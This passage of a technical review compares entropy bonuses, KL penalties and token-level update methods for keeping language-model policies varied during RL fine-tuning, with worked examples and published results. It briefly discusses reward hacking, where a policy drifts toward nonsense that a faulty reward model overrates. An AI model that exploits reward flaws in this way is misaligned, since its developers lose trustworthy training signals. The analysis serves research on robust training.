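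Their explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference model and pulls it back, while an entropy bonus has no such restoring force. The bonus is larger for any text the policy finds unlikely, including text that is unlikely because it makes no sense. In the entropy runs, the KL divergence between successive policies kept increasing during training, and tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't stop this in the 2.8B model. With a KL penalty, the steps between policies stayed small, even in runs with a weaker penalty that eventually overoptimised. Small steps can still add up to a large drift from the reference model, as the earlier analysis of trust regions also found.

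The comparison is slightly uneven because Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term by the length of the summary but not the KL term. For a 50-token summary, their largest entropy coefficient amounts to 0.01 per nat of the whole summary's entropy, a fifth of the KL coefficient. But a stronger bonus would probably not have helped, because it would have pushed the policy towards random text. In the three-answer example, raising α from 0.1 to 1 cuts the share of nonsense only from 79% to 38%. If there were many nonsense texts instead of one, raising α would eventually increase that share.

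Each configuration ran only once, so chance may explain why the 2.8B model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one. The models are small by current standards, and summarisation was the only task, because an attempt to use a dialogue dataset failed when the baselines could not be reproduced. The reward model also stayed the same throughout, which is the most important limitation for a shifting reward. These experiments are good evidence that an entropy bonus alone doesn't protect a language model from a faulty reward model, but they don't show which policy would adapt better once developers corrected the fault, or whether raters who saw the bad summaries would have corrected the fault in time.

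### Similarity to the reference model is not variety

In the three-answer example, the KL penalty keeps A nine times as likely as B, although their scores are equal. This ratio comes from the reference model, and changing β doesn't affect it. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the same is true for any task where all correct answers earn the same reward, such as mathematics problems whose answers a program checks. If the reference model gives one correct method a thousand times as often as another, so does the best policy.

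Unequal rewards cause the opposite problem. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards are 0.1 apart, their probabilities differ by a factor of about 10⁴³ when β = 0.001, a setting of β that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. An entropy bonus with the same coefficient has the same effect. Slocum and colleagues make the point with disagreements between people. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a penalty with β = 0.1 produce a policy that gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, provided the reference model favours neither answer.

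Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes such losses of variety or prevents them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that it prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on one or a few outputs, because its optimum gives every answer a probability above zero. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, an effect the penalty can reduce only if its coefficient is well tuned. These accounts differ largely because they judge variety by different standards. The penalty leaves more variety than training on the reward alone would, but much less than a population of raters has. Giving every answer a probability above zero also does little to preserve variety when that probability is 10⁻⁴³.

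A policy that gives B one time in ten explores well enough, since B appears in almost every batch. GX-Chen and colleagues call it a failure because they want all high-reward answers to have high probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a slightly more cautious claim in the abstract of its 2026 conference version than in its title: common settings "tend to" concentrate the optimum on one high-reward region.

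Their simplest experiment suggests that training can lose more variety than the optimum requires. They rewarded a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, for writing either "1" or "2" in the correct format. Across a range of coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the digits. In most cases it was 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula predicts that the original ratio should survive, so something in the training process must have widened it. This may be partly because a policy gradient reinforces common answers more often than rare ones. While the policy still makes formatting mistakes, the more common of two equally good answers gains faster. The abstract of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise argues that weak exploration and weak regularisation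 do not fully explain the collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward. Any answer y that scores above a threshold gets

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

where z is the high-scoring answer that the reference model finds most likely. The second term refunds the charge for being less likely than z, so all answers above the threshold become equally probable. With this change many runs on the digit task wrote 1 and 2 about equally often. In the three-answer example, however, the nonsense answer also clears a threshold of 1. It gets the same refund, and its share rises from 0.0007% to one third. A related remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse*, which divides each reward by the outcome's probability, aims for probabilities proportional to reward. Without a KL penalty, that would give the nonsense answer 37.5%.

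Both remedies are therefore safer with an accurate checker than with a learned reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested theirs with a learned reward model, training Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions and scoring its answers with a second reward model. The original model averaged 1.17 and GRPO 1.32. The new method averaged 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with the KL penalty in the opposite direction, with standard errors of about 0.1. It also produced slightly more distinct kinds of answer. The results show no sign of collapse into nonsense, but the two reward models may miss the same faults.

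### Separate weights for variety and similarity

Slocum and colleagues take the penalty apart and give each half its own coefficient:

J(π) = Σ π(a) · [r(a) + β log π_ref(a)] + α · H(π).

The best policy is then

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(β/α) · exp(r(a)/α).

This is the ordinary KL penalty when α = β and the entropy bonus when β = 0. Raising α above β flattens the policy by weakening the influence of both the reference model and the reward. In the three-answer example, this spreads probability more evenly across the good answers but also raises the probability of the nonsense answer.

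| α | β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of nonsense C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 57% | 37% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 11% | 11% | 79% |

Doubling α raises B from 10% to 25%, but about one answer in 470 is then nonsense. That rate may be acceptable when collecting comparisons, since a rater can discard nonsense quickly, but a deployed system would need a stricter limit.

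Slocum and colleagues tested separate weights on Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They used a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of comparisons. DPO needs no separate reward model because the formula for the optimum lets the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward. They held β at 0.1, raised α, and compared the results with those from a standard DPO model sampled at higher temperatures, the usual way to get more varied text. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, raising α gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature. High temperatures also turned DPO's text into gibberish, while a large α made answers worse but left most of them intelligible.

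The extra variety helped on problems that the model rarely solved. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method scored 10% higher than standard DPO. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. Standard DPO was better on easy and medium questions, because one good approach was enough.

But this training never samples from the policy, so the policy can't be rewarded for producing nonsense that a reward model overrates. SimPO also worked in that setting, but the corresponding entropy bonus failed in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments when the policy generated its own answers. It is still unclear whether separate weights remain safe in online training on a reward model, and the last column of the table is a reason to raise α cautiously.

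### When the new reward favours an unlikely answer

The formula stays the same if the nonsense answer C is replaced with an excellent answer, D, that the reference model also gives once in a million samples. At β = 0.1, D must score about 1.38 higher than A and B before the best policy gives it half the time. The penalty depends only on how unlikely an answer is under the reference model, so it suppresses rare good answers as strongly as rare bad ones.

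How quickly a policy follows a changed reward then depends on whether the reference model happens to agree with the change. Take the earlier two-answer case, in which A earns 1 and B earns 0 until the rewards swap, with natural policy gradient, η = 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.2. An entropy bonus takes 35 rounds to bring the answers level. The corresponding results for a KL penalty, from a policy that had settled before the swap, depend on the reference model's probability for B:

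- If the reference model gives B 90% of the time, the answers draw level after 17 rounds.
- If it gives B 10% of the time, they need 63 rounds.
- If it gives B once in a million samples, they never draw level. The best policy under the new reward still gives B only about 0.015% of the time.

In the last case, B wins only if the reward gap divided by β exceeds 13.8, so a weaker penalty (a smaller β) would let it win. But a weaker penalty would also let through any nonsense that the reward model overrates by a similar amount.

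Training can become unstable if the reference model is very narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied this in control tasks, with a reference policy built from expert behaviour. It fixed the reference policy's average actions at a level that earned 60% of the best performance and varied only the policy's spread. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the gradients grew without limit, and learning slowed or stopped. For Gaussian policies this follows from the earlier formula for the divergence, which divides by the square of the spread. A language model doesn't have a spread in this sense, but a reference model that has already been through RLHF may give near-zero probability to answers that a later reward model favours.

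### Moving the reference model

Developers can reduce this resistance by replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this periodically during training for reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that training on checkable answers tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty comes to dominate the objective. ProRL resets the reference model and the optimiser's internal state but keeps the penalty. The policy can then keep changing because the penalty applies only to its distance from the latest copy.

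*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes when such a reset is useful. Extending one run caused a sharp drop in validation scores on Codeforces programming problems. In other runs, progress levelled off while the KL divergence suddenly rose. A hard reset of both the reference model and the optimiser restored stability and allowed further progress. Because both were reset together, we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the new reference model.

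Resets also weaken the protection against a faulty reward. If each stage trains until it reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, n stages produce

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(n · r(a)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference model. This is the optimum for a single stage with a penalty n times weaker. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, each stage multiplies the odds of the nonsense answer by 7.4. It begins at one in a million and reaches 55% by the end of the seventh stage, even though the policy never moves far from its current reference model.

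Resets cause a second problem when the reward changes. With a fixed reference model, the best policy depends only on the latest reward, so training to the optimum erases the effect of earlier ones. With a reset after every stage, the rewards from all past stages add up in the exponent. Suppose the original model gives A 90% of the time and β = 0.2. Three stages that favour A reduce B's probability to about 3 in 100 million. If the rewards for A and B then swap, a policy with resets needs four stages to prefer B, while a policy with the original reference model needs one. Resets help a policy reach answers that the original model found unlikely, but they slow its return to answers that earlier rewards made unlikely. ProRL's rewards came from checkers with fixed rules, so its results don't test resets under a changing reward.

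Recent training recipes differ mainly according to where the reward comes from. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the move to reasoning models. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied open recipe, removes the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, to avoid reward hacking. *ProRL* and *Scaling Up RL* keep the penalty and move the reference model instead. An accurate checker makes it much safer to drop the penalty, because fluent nonsense no longer earns a high score. DAPO's explanation of the penalty still applies to RLHF with a learned reward model, where the aim is to align the model without moving it too far from where it started.

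## The case for controlling entropy through the policy update

An entropy bonus and a KL penalty both change the objective. Developers can also leave the objective alone and change how far each update moves the probabilities of particular tokens. Research on this approach grew quickly in 2025, after many developers of reasoning models had dropped the KL penalty and seen token entropy collapse. Almost all the experiments use a fixed reward, but the theory behind them also predicts how entropy behaves when the reward changes.

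### How GRPO updates tokens

Most of these experiments use GRPO, which normalises each answer's reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. The group's average reward replaces the estimate that PPO normally gets from a second trained network. The normalised reward is the answer's advantage. GRPO applies it to every token in the answer, then clips each token's probability ratio as PPO does. Suppose the policy writes six answers and only one is correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the correct answer's tokens get an advantage of +2.24 and the wrong answers' tokens get −0.45. If five of the six are correct, the tokens of each correct answer get only +0.45.

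GRPO therefore reinforces a rare correct answer five times as strongly as a common one, but this may not be enough to preserve variety. The change in entropy depends on the individual tokens, while the advantage applies to the whole answer, and even an unusual answer consists mostly of tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability.

### Why entropy usually falls

Raising the probability of a likely token concentrates the distribution, and raising the probability of a rare token spreads it out. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a formula. For a policy that stores a separate raw score for each token, one policy-gradient update with learning rate η changes the entropy by approximately

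ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a)),

where Cov is the covariance over tokens drawn from the policy. The covariance is positive when the policy's favourite tokens also have the highest advantages, and entropy then falls. Petrenko and colleagues derived an equivalent formula, along with a more general one for networks whose weights affect many tokens at once.

The table shows how much two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each contribute to the change in entropy when η = 1. In the first case the more likely token earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and in the second the rewards are swapped.

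| Token | log π minus its average | Advantage, likelier token rewarded | Contribution to ΔH | Advantage after the swap | Contribution to ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.22 | +0.1 | −0.018 | −0.1 | +0.018 |
| 0.1 | −1.98 | −0.9 | −0.018 | +0.9 | +0.018 |
| Total | | | −0.036 | | +0.036 |

Entropy starts at 0.325 nats. After one update, it falls to about 0.29 in the first case and rises to about 0.36 in the second. After a swap, it keeps rising until the two tokens are equally likely, then falls as the newly favoured token becomes more likely than the other. A temporary rise in token entropy after developers retrain a reward model may therefore mean only that the policy is moving from one answer to another. This rise is hard to see in a collapsed policy. When the token probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the first update after the swap adds about 2,600 times less entropy than when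 they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Cui and colleagues checked the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO that made one update per batch and used no clipping. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed very similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling, and it was higher on easier prompts. Their explanation is that a pretrained model is fairly well calibrated, so the answers to which it gives high probability are often correct. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which unlikely answers receive a reward of 1 and likely answers receive 0, and the policy becomes flatter.

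In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, GRPO made two passes over each batch and lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while RLOO, which made a single update per batch, lost considerably less.

The covariance should usually be positive in RLHF too, because once a policy has trained on a reward model for a while, its likely answers are the ones the reward model scores highly. The sign can change only where a new reward model disagrees with the old one and the policy still samples the answers they disagree about.

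### What falling entropy says about accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families on mathematics and programming. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and training used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800, both figures were above 93%. In every run, validation accuracy R closely followed the curve

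R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy is zero. The remaining room for improvement is a · (exp(H) − 1), or 0.65a at 0.5 nats and only 0.105a at 0.1 nats.

For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on programming. Switching among the algorithms GRPO, RLOO and PRIME did not change the curve.

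The fit doesn't show that a lack of entropy stops the learning, even though a policy on this curve seems to trade entropy for accuracy until no entropy is left. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could connect them even if the model had run out of problems it could learn. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other models and with off-policy data. When Cui and colleagues later raised entropy deliberately, they found no relationship between its level and the model's performance.

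Other evidence is mixed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* treats the causal question as open, partly because some researchers trained models to minimise entropy and also saw improvements. Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with higher entropy during training tended to end with higher test accuracy, and that entropy at the end of training mattered much less. But their runs used different algorithms, so the higher entropy may not have caused the higher accuracy.

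The reasons to worry about low entropy are stronger if training will continue on a new reward. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites an analysis in which a policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient during continued training. Confident mistakes are the hardest to correct later, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models are worse calibrated when their entropy collapses more severely.

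### Why a plain bonus is hard to tune

Cui and colleagues first tried the standard remedies, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. Entropy bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than the other baselines. The KL penalty also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

The size of the vocabulary helps explain why the workable range is so narrow. Suppose at some position one sensible token is worth 0.1 more than each of 150,000 nonsense tokens. Under an entropy bonus with coefficient α, the best policy makes the sensible token exp(0.1/α) times as likely as each nonsense token. The table shows the combined probability of the nonsense tokens and the chance that a whole answer avoids them if every position is like this one.

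| α | Nonsense at each position | 512 tokens without nonsense | 4,096 tokens without nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.005 | 0.03% | 85% | 28% |
| 0.001 | practically none | almost always | almost always |

Halving the coefficient turns a useless policy into one that writes sensible short answers but usually spoils long ones. The value of 0.1 is only illustrative. A smaller difference in reward lowers the threshold coefficient, but the change is just as abrupt. Real answers contain positions with large differences and positions with small ones, so no single coefficient suits every position.

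*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about length. If each token has a probability ε of being invalid, an answer of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with different limits on answer length. On MATH, a set of competition problems, entropy bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy when answers could have at most 512 tokens. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every coefficient they tried reduced accuracy. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers into a target value, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the score by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens it lowered the score by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without the bonus to almost zero.

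### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Trust Region Entropy (TRE), rewards randomness only among tokens that are already plausible under the policy. The "trust region" is this set of tokens, not a limit on the size of an update. One version, TRE-K, uses the two most likely tokens, and the other, TRE-P, uses the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches 99%. TRE rescales the probabilities within the set to sum to 1, calculates their entropy, and multiplies it by log V / log n, where V is the size of the vocabulary and n is the size of the set. For two tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, this factor is about 17, so TRE's coefficient of 0.001 acts much more strongly on plausible tokens than the same coefficient in a plain entropy bonus.

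The table compares TRE-P with PPO and with PPO plus a plain bonus. The first four rows show the percentage of problems solved, and the last two show a reward model's average score.

| Model and task | PPO | Plain bonus | TRE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| 1.5B, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| 7B, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| 7B, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| 1.5B, human preferences | 3.24 | 3.19 | 3.88 |
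| 7B, human preferences | 2.88 | 2.87 | 3.03 |

The gains on checkable problems are small but consistent. The preference results are closer to RLHF, but they are harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues scored the finished policies with the same reward model used in training and set aside the question of reward hacking. The 1.5B reward model's scores ranged from about −3.5 to 4.0, so TRE-P's average of 3.88 is close to the maximum. The policy may have reached that score by writing better answers or, since these runs had no KL penalty, by exploiting the reward model's faults. Human ratings would be needed to distinguish the two.

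Entropy may collapse more slowly under a learned reward. With plain PPO, the average probability of the most likely token approached 0.99 on the two reasoning tasks, compared with about 0.88 on the preference task. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the all-or-nothing reward for reasoning problems.

TRE-P is better suited to preventing collapse than to reversing it. If one token already has a probability of 0.999, it reaches the 99% threshold alone, so the bonus at that position is zero. TRE-K would keep rewarding the second most likely token, but it was less stable on Countdown, where the most likely token's average probability dropped to about 0.67 midway through training.

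### Letting rare tokens rise faster

DAPO, the open recipe that dropped the KL penalty, also raised PPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower limit at 0.2. One update can then raise a token's probability by up to 28% but still lower it by only 20%. This mostly helps rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by even 20%. The good answer in the earlier example, which starts with a probability of 0.001, needs 26 updates to pass 0.5 instead of 35. The per-action limits in TRGPPO help far more.

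*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) confirms that the direction matters, finding that raising the upper limit slowed or even reversed entropy collapse, while loosening the lower limit made it worse. But the rule has no target entropy, so it has no set level at which to stop adding entropy. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-32B, DAPO's best checkpoints had about four times their initial entropy on one task and six times on another. Cui and colleagues found that the higher limit helped early in training, but performance then levelled off and declined.

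### Limiting a few influential tokens

Cui and colleagues use the covariance directly in their methods. For each token in a batch, they multiply its log-probability minus the batch average by its advantage minus the batch average. They then weaken the updates for some of the tokens whose products are unusually large.

- Clip-Cov takes tokens with products between 1 and 5, picks some of them at random, and removes their gradients. The number removed equals 0.02% of the batch.
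- KL-Cov penalises the tokens with the very largest products for moving away from the policy that generated them. It applied to 0.2% of tokens in the 7B model and 0.02% in the 32B model.

Changing so few tokens can matter because the positive and negative contributions to the overall covariance nearly cancel. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average product over all tokens was 0.003. The top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.1, so they alone contributed about 0.006 to that average, and without them it would have been slightly negative.

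The largest products probably come from rare tokens in wrong answers, rather than from the likely tokens with high advantages that Cui and colleagues describe as the danger. If token entropy is 0.3 nats, the log-probability of a near-certain token is only 0.3 above the average, so even an advantage of 2.6 gives a product below 0.8. The log-probability of a token with a probability of 0.01 is 4.3 below the average, so an advantage of −1 in a wrong answer gives a product of 4.3. By this arithmetic, both methods preserve variety mainly by reducing the penalty on rare tokens in wrong answers. Some of those tokens are worth keeping for a later reward and others are mistakes, but the methods can't distinguish between them.

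Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with an upper limit of 0.28 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These published averages differ slightly from the plain means of the seven scores. On the 7B model, Clip-Cov has a slightly higher plain mean than KL-Cov, but both still clearly beat GRPO. After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it stayed more than ten times as high under KL-Cov.

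Huang and colleagues found that TRE-P did better than KL-Cov on all their tasks, though only by 0.05 percentage points on MATH with the smaller model. They applied KL-Cov's penalty to 20% of tokens, at least a hundred times the share that Cui and colleagues used, so they didn't test KL-Cov at its recommended setting.

*What Broke & Why* recommends Clip-Cov for runs whose outputs are losing variety, but notes that the method doesn't hold entropy at a target. In one of its runs with Clip-Cov, the model improved early, then its answers kept getting shorter. A comparison run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, provides scripts for applying KL-Cov to 7B and 32B models. The scripts make KL-Cov easy to adopt but don't show how many developers use it.

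### Steering entropy towards a target

Petrenko and colleagues' REPO changes each token's advantage according to how rare the token is:

A_new(a) = A(a) − β · (log π(a) − average log π).

In its basic form, REPO-D, this is mathematically the same as an entropy bonus. It is more practical because it needs only the probability of the sampled token, while an exact bonus needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. In their main experiments, Petrenko and colleagues used REPO-R, a variant that makes β proportional to the size of the advantage. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the strongest setting of REPO-R increases the reinforcement by 23% if the answer was correct and reduces the punishment by 23% if the answer was wrong, while the updates for near-certain tokens hardly change.

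A controller adjusts the strength of this effect, using the policy's entropy at the start of training as its target. It doubles the strength whenever entropy is below the target and halves it whenever entropy is above. Once the strength becomes very small, its sign can flip, and REPO then starts reducing entropy.

ADAPO applies the same idea to DAPO's clipping. It starts with an upper limit of 0.28, raises it by 5% after each iteration in which entropy is too low, and lowers it by 5% when entropy is too high. The limit stays between 0.2 and 0.32.

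Petrenko and colleagues tested these methods on AppWorld, where a model writes Python code to operate simulated apps, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. The table shows Qwen3-32B's percentage success rates, averaged over three runs, and how much entropy had changed by the best checkpoint.

| Method | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | Entropy change | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Entropy change |
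|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67 | 46 | −57% | 51 | 36 | +40% |
| GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus | 71 | 49 | +27% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| REPO-R | 73 | 54 | +7% | 49 | 35 | +117% |
| DAPO | 73 | 52 | +298% | 43 | 31 | +519% |
| ADAPO | 78 | 58 | +102% | 46 | 34 | +198% |
| RLOO | 77 | 61 | −36% | 53 | 39 | +28% |

On AppWorld, REPO-R improved on GRPO and ADAPO improved on DAPO. The adaptive entropy bonus, which used the same controller as REPO-R, scored close to it. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the two were only a point apart on both test sets. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adjusting the coefficient during training, which can also be done with an entropy bonus. On AIME, GRPO scored higher than REPO-R, ADAPO and DAPO. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the base models had already trained heavily on similar problems. They also chose the best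 AIME checkpoints using the test problems, which makes small differences in AIME scores unreliable.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found that giving larger advantages to tokens at uncertain positions can speed up entropy collapse. Entropy changes fastest at those positions, so larger advantages amplify any existing trend, including a decline. REPO instead favours rare tokens.

EntroPIC, from Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, borrows a standard method from engineering, proportional-integral control. It adjusts only tokens with probabilities above 0.95. If such a token appears in a correct answer, EntroPIC multiplies its update by 1 + α, and if it appears in a wrong answer, by 1 − α. (Here α is a control setting and not an entropy coefficient.) Reinforcing a near-certain token lowers entropy and punishing it raises entropy, so changing the balance between the two steers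 entropy in either direction. The setting depends on the current error and on all past errors:

αₜ = K_p · (Hₜ − H_target) + K_i · Σ (past H − H_target).

Suppose the target is 0.1 nats and entropy has been stuck at 0.05 for 100 steps. With their values of 1 for K_p and 0.01 for K_i, the first term is −0.05 and the second has accumulated to about −0.05. The total of −0.1 makes the reinforcement of near-certain tokens 10% weaker and their punishment 10% stronger. The second term keeps getting more negative until entropy reaches the target. Yang and colleagues proved that the first term is enough when training makes one update per batch, but that methods which reuse data need both.

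Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. With one update per batch, GRPO averaged 55.2% across six benchmarks and EntroPIC averaged 58.7%, while Clip-Cov and KL-Cov failed because entropy rose out of control. When training reused data, GRPO averaged 49.3%, EntroPIC with only the first term averaged 52.2%, and the full method averaged 54.7%. EntroPIC's main weakness is that developers have to choose the target entropy by hand, and the right value depends on the model and the task.

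A fixed target could also cause problems when the reward changes. The two-token example shows entropy rising while a policy moves from an old answer to a new one. If this happens on many prompts at once, average entropy rises above the target and the controllers act to lower it. REPO-R would then weaken the reinforcement of rare correct tokens, ADAPO would return its upper limit to 0.2 within seven iterations, and EntroPIC would reduce the punishment of the old answers. All three would slow the move to the new answers. Developers could avoid this by raising the target or pausing the controller for a while after they retrain the reward model.

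### Collapse caused by rounding

Some reported collapses may have come from rounding errors. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format, before calculating the ratio that PPO clips. They proved that the rounded ratio is too high on average. Rewarded tokens therefore reach the upper limit too early, and punished tokens reach the lower limit too late. This has the opposite effect to DAPO's asymmetric limits, so it reduces entropy.

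The average rounding error derived in their proof is tiny, making the ratio about 0.008% too high for a token with a probability of 0.01. Their experiments are more convincing. Rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but in the predicted direction. They then trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO, calculating the ratio in full precision and switching the rest of training to float16, a more precise 16-bit format. In curves averaged over three runs, entropy collapsed without these changes and grew rapidly with them.

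But rounding can't explain every collapse. Cui and colleagues' test of the covariance formula used no clipping, and entropy still fell throughout. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding made no measurable difference to RLOO with one update per batch. The rounding problem mainly affects comparisons between clipping methods, since a rule designed to preserve entropy may fail only because of the number format.

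### Good results without entropy control

RLOO had no explicit entropy control in Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, yet with Qwen3-32B it scored highest on AppWorld's challenge set and both AIME sets. On AppWorld's normal set it was one point behind ADAPO. Its entropy fell by 36% on AppWorld, so good performance doesn't require holding entropy at its starting level. This fits Yang and colleagues' results, in which plain GRPO with one update per batch scored 55.2%, slightly more than EntroPIC scored when training reused data.

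Making only one update per batch leaves some of the hardware idle, because the system has to finish generating answers with the current policy before each update. Methods that tolerate slightly older data can generate answers and update the policy at the same time. Entropy control is most useful for these faster methods, because it reduces the damage from reusing data.

The choice of base model can matter as much as the algorithm. When Petrenko and colleagues repeated the AppWorld experiments with the older Qwen2.5-32B, RLOO's entropy collapsed quickly, while LOOP, a close relative of GRPO that reuses data, kept much more entropy. LOOP scored 75% on the normal set and RLOO 72%, whereas RLOO had scored higher than LOOP with Qwen3-32B.

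## The case that exploration needs direction and not only randomness

A controller that holds entropy at a target determines how random a policy is, but leaves to chance which answers the policy tries. Some researchers think exploration should instead focus on what is least known, which in RLHF means answers whose quality the comparisons so far leave uncertain. An entropy bonus ignores this uncertainty and gives the same reward to two equally rare answers, even if raters have judged one fifty times and never seen the other. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists entropy regularisation as one of several ways to explore, alongside temperature sampling, novelty rewards, tree search and the ordering of training problems.

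### Twenty correct choices in a row

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options. Only one sequence earns a reward, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. Choosing uniformly at random gives the highest possible entropy and succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). An entropy bonus can't improve on this, because until the first success the policy has only the bonus to optimise. An agent that remembers which choices ended its earlier attempts needs 11 attempts on average and never more than 21, since each failure reveals the correct option at one step.

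Direction helps here because the agent learns from its failures. If it found out only at the end of each attempt that something had gone wrong, it could avoid repeating sequences but would still need about 524,000 attempts on average. Directed exploration therefore depends on each attempt providing information about others. Reward models can provide this information because one new comparison changes the predicted scores of many similar answers.

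### A settled answer and a disputed one

A developer can find where the comparisons leave the reward uncertain by training several reward models on the same data from different random starting weights. Suppose three such models all score one rare answer 0.5, but score a second, equally rare answer 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The two answers have the same average score and the same probability, so an entropy bonus treats them alike. However, the standard deviation of the scores is zero for the first answer and about 0.33 for the second. If the developer adds this standard deviation to the reward, under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the second answer becomes about 26 times as likely as the first.

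The benefit comes when raters see the disputed answer. Against another answer that every model scores 0.5, the lowest-scoring model predicts that the disputed answer wins 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring model predicts 60%. The settled answer can't separate the models because all three predict an even split. A single comparison is weak evidence. If either the 40% or the 60% model is right, it takes about 38 comparisons on average for the evidence to favour that model over the other by 20 to 1. The bonus therefore has to keep the policy sampling such answers until the models agree.

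### Adding disagreement to the reward

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method called RUNE. The policy trains on

r_total = (average predicted reward) + λₜ · (standard deviation of the predictions),

with λₜ = λ₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ, so the weight on disagreement shrinks at every training step t. They used three reward networks and λ₀ = 0.05. The networks' outputs lay between −1 and 1, which limits the bonus to about 0.047 per step. Like the small entropy bonus in the 2017 robot experiments, it matters mainly where the predicted reward hardly distinguishes between actions.

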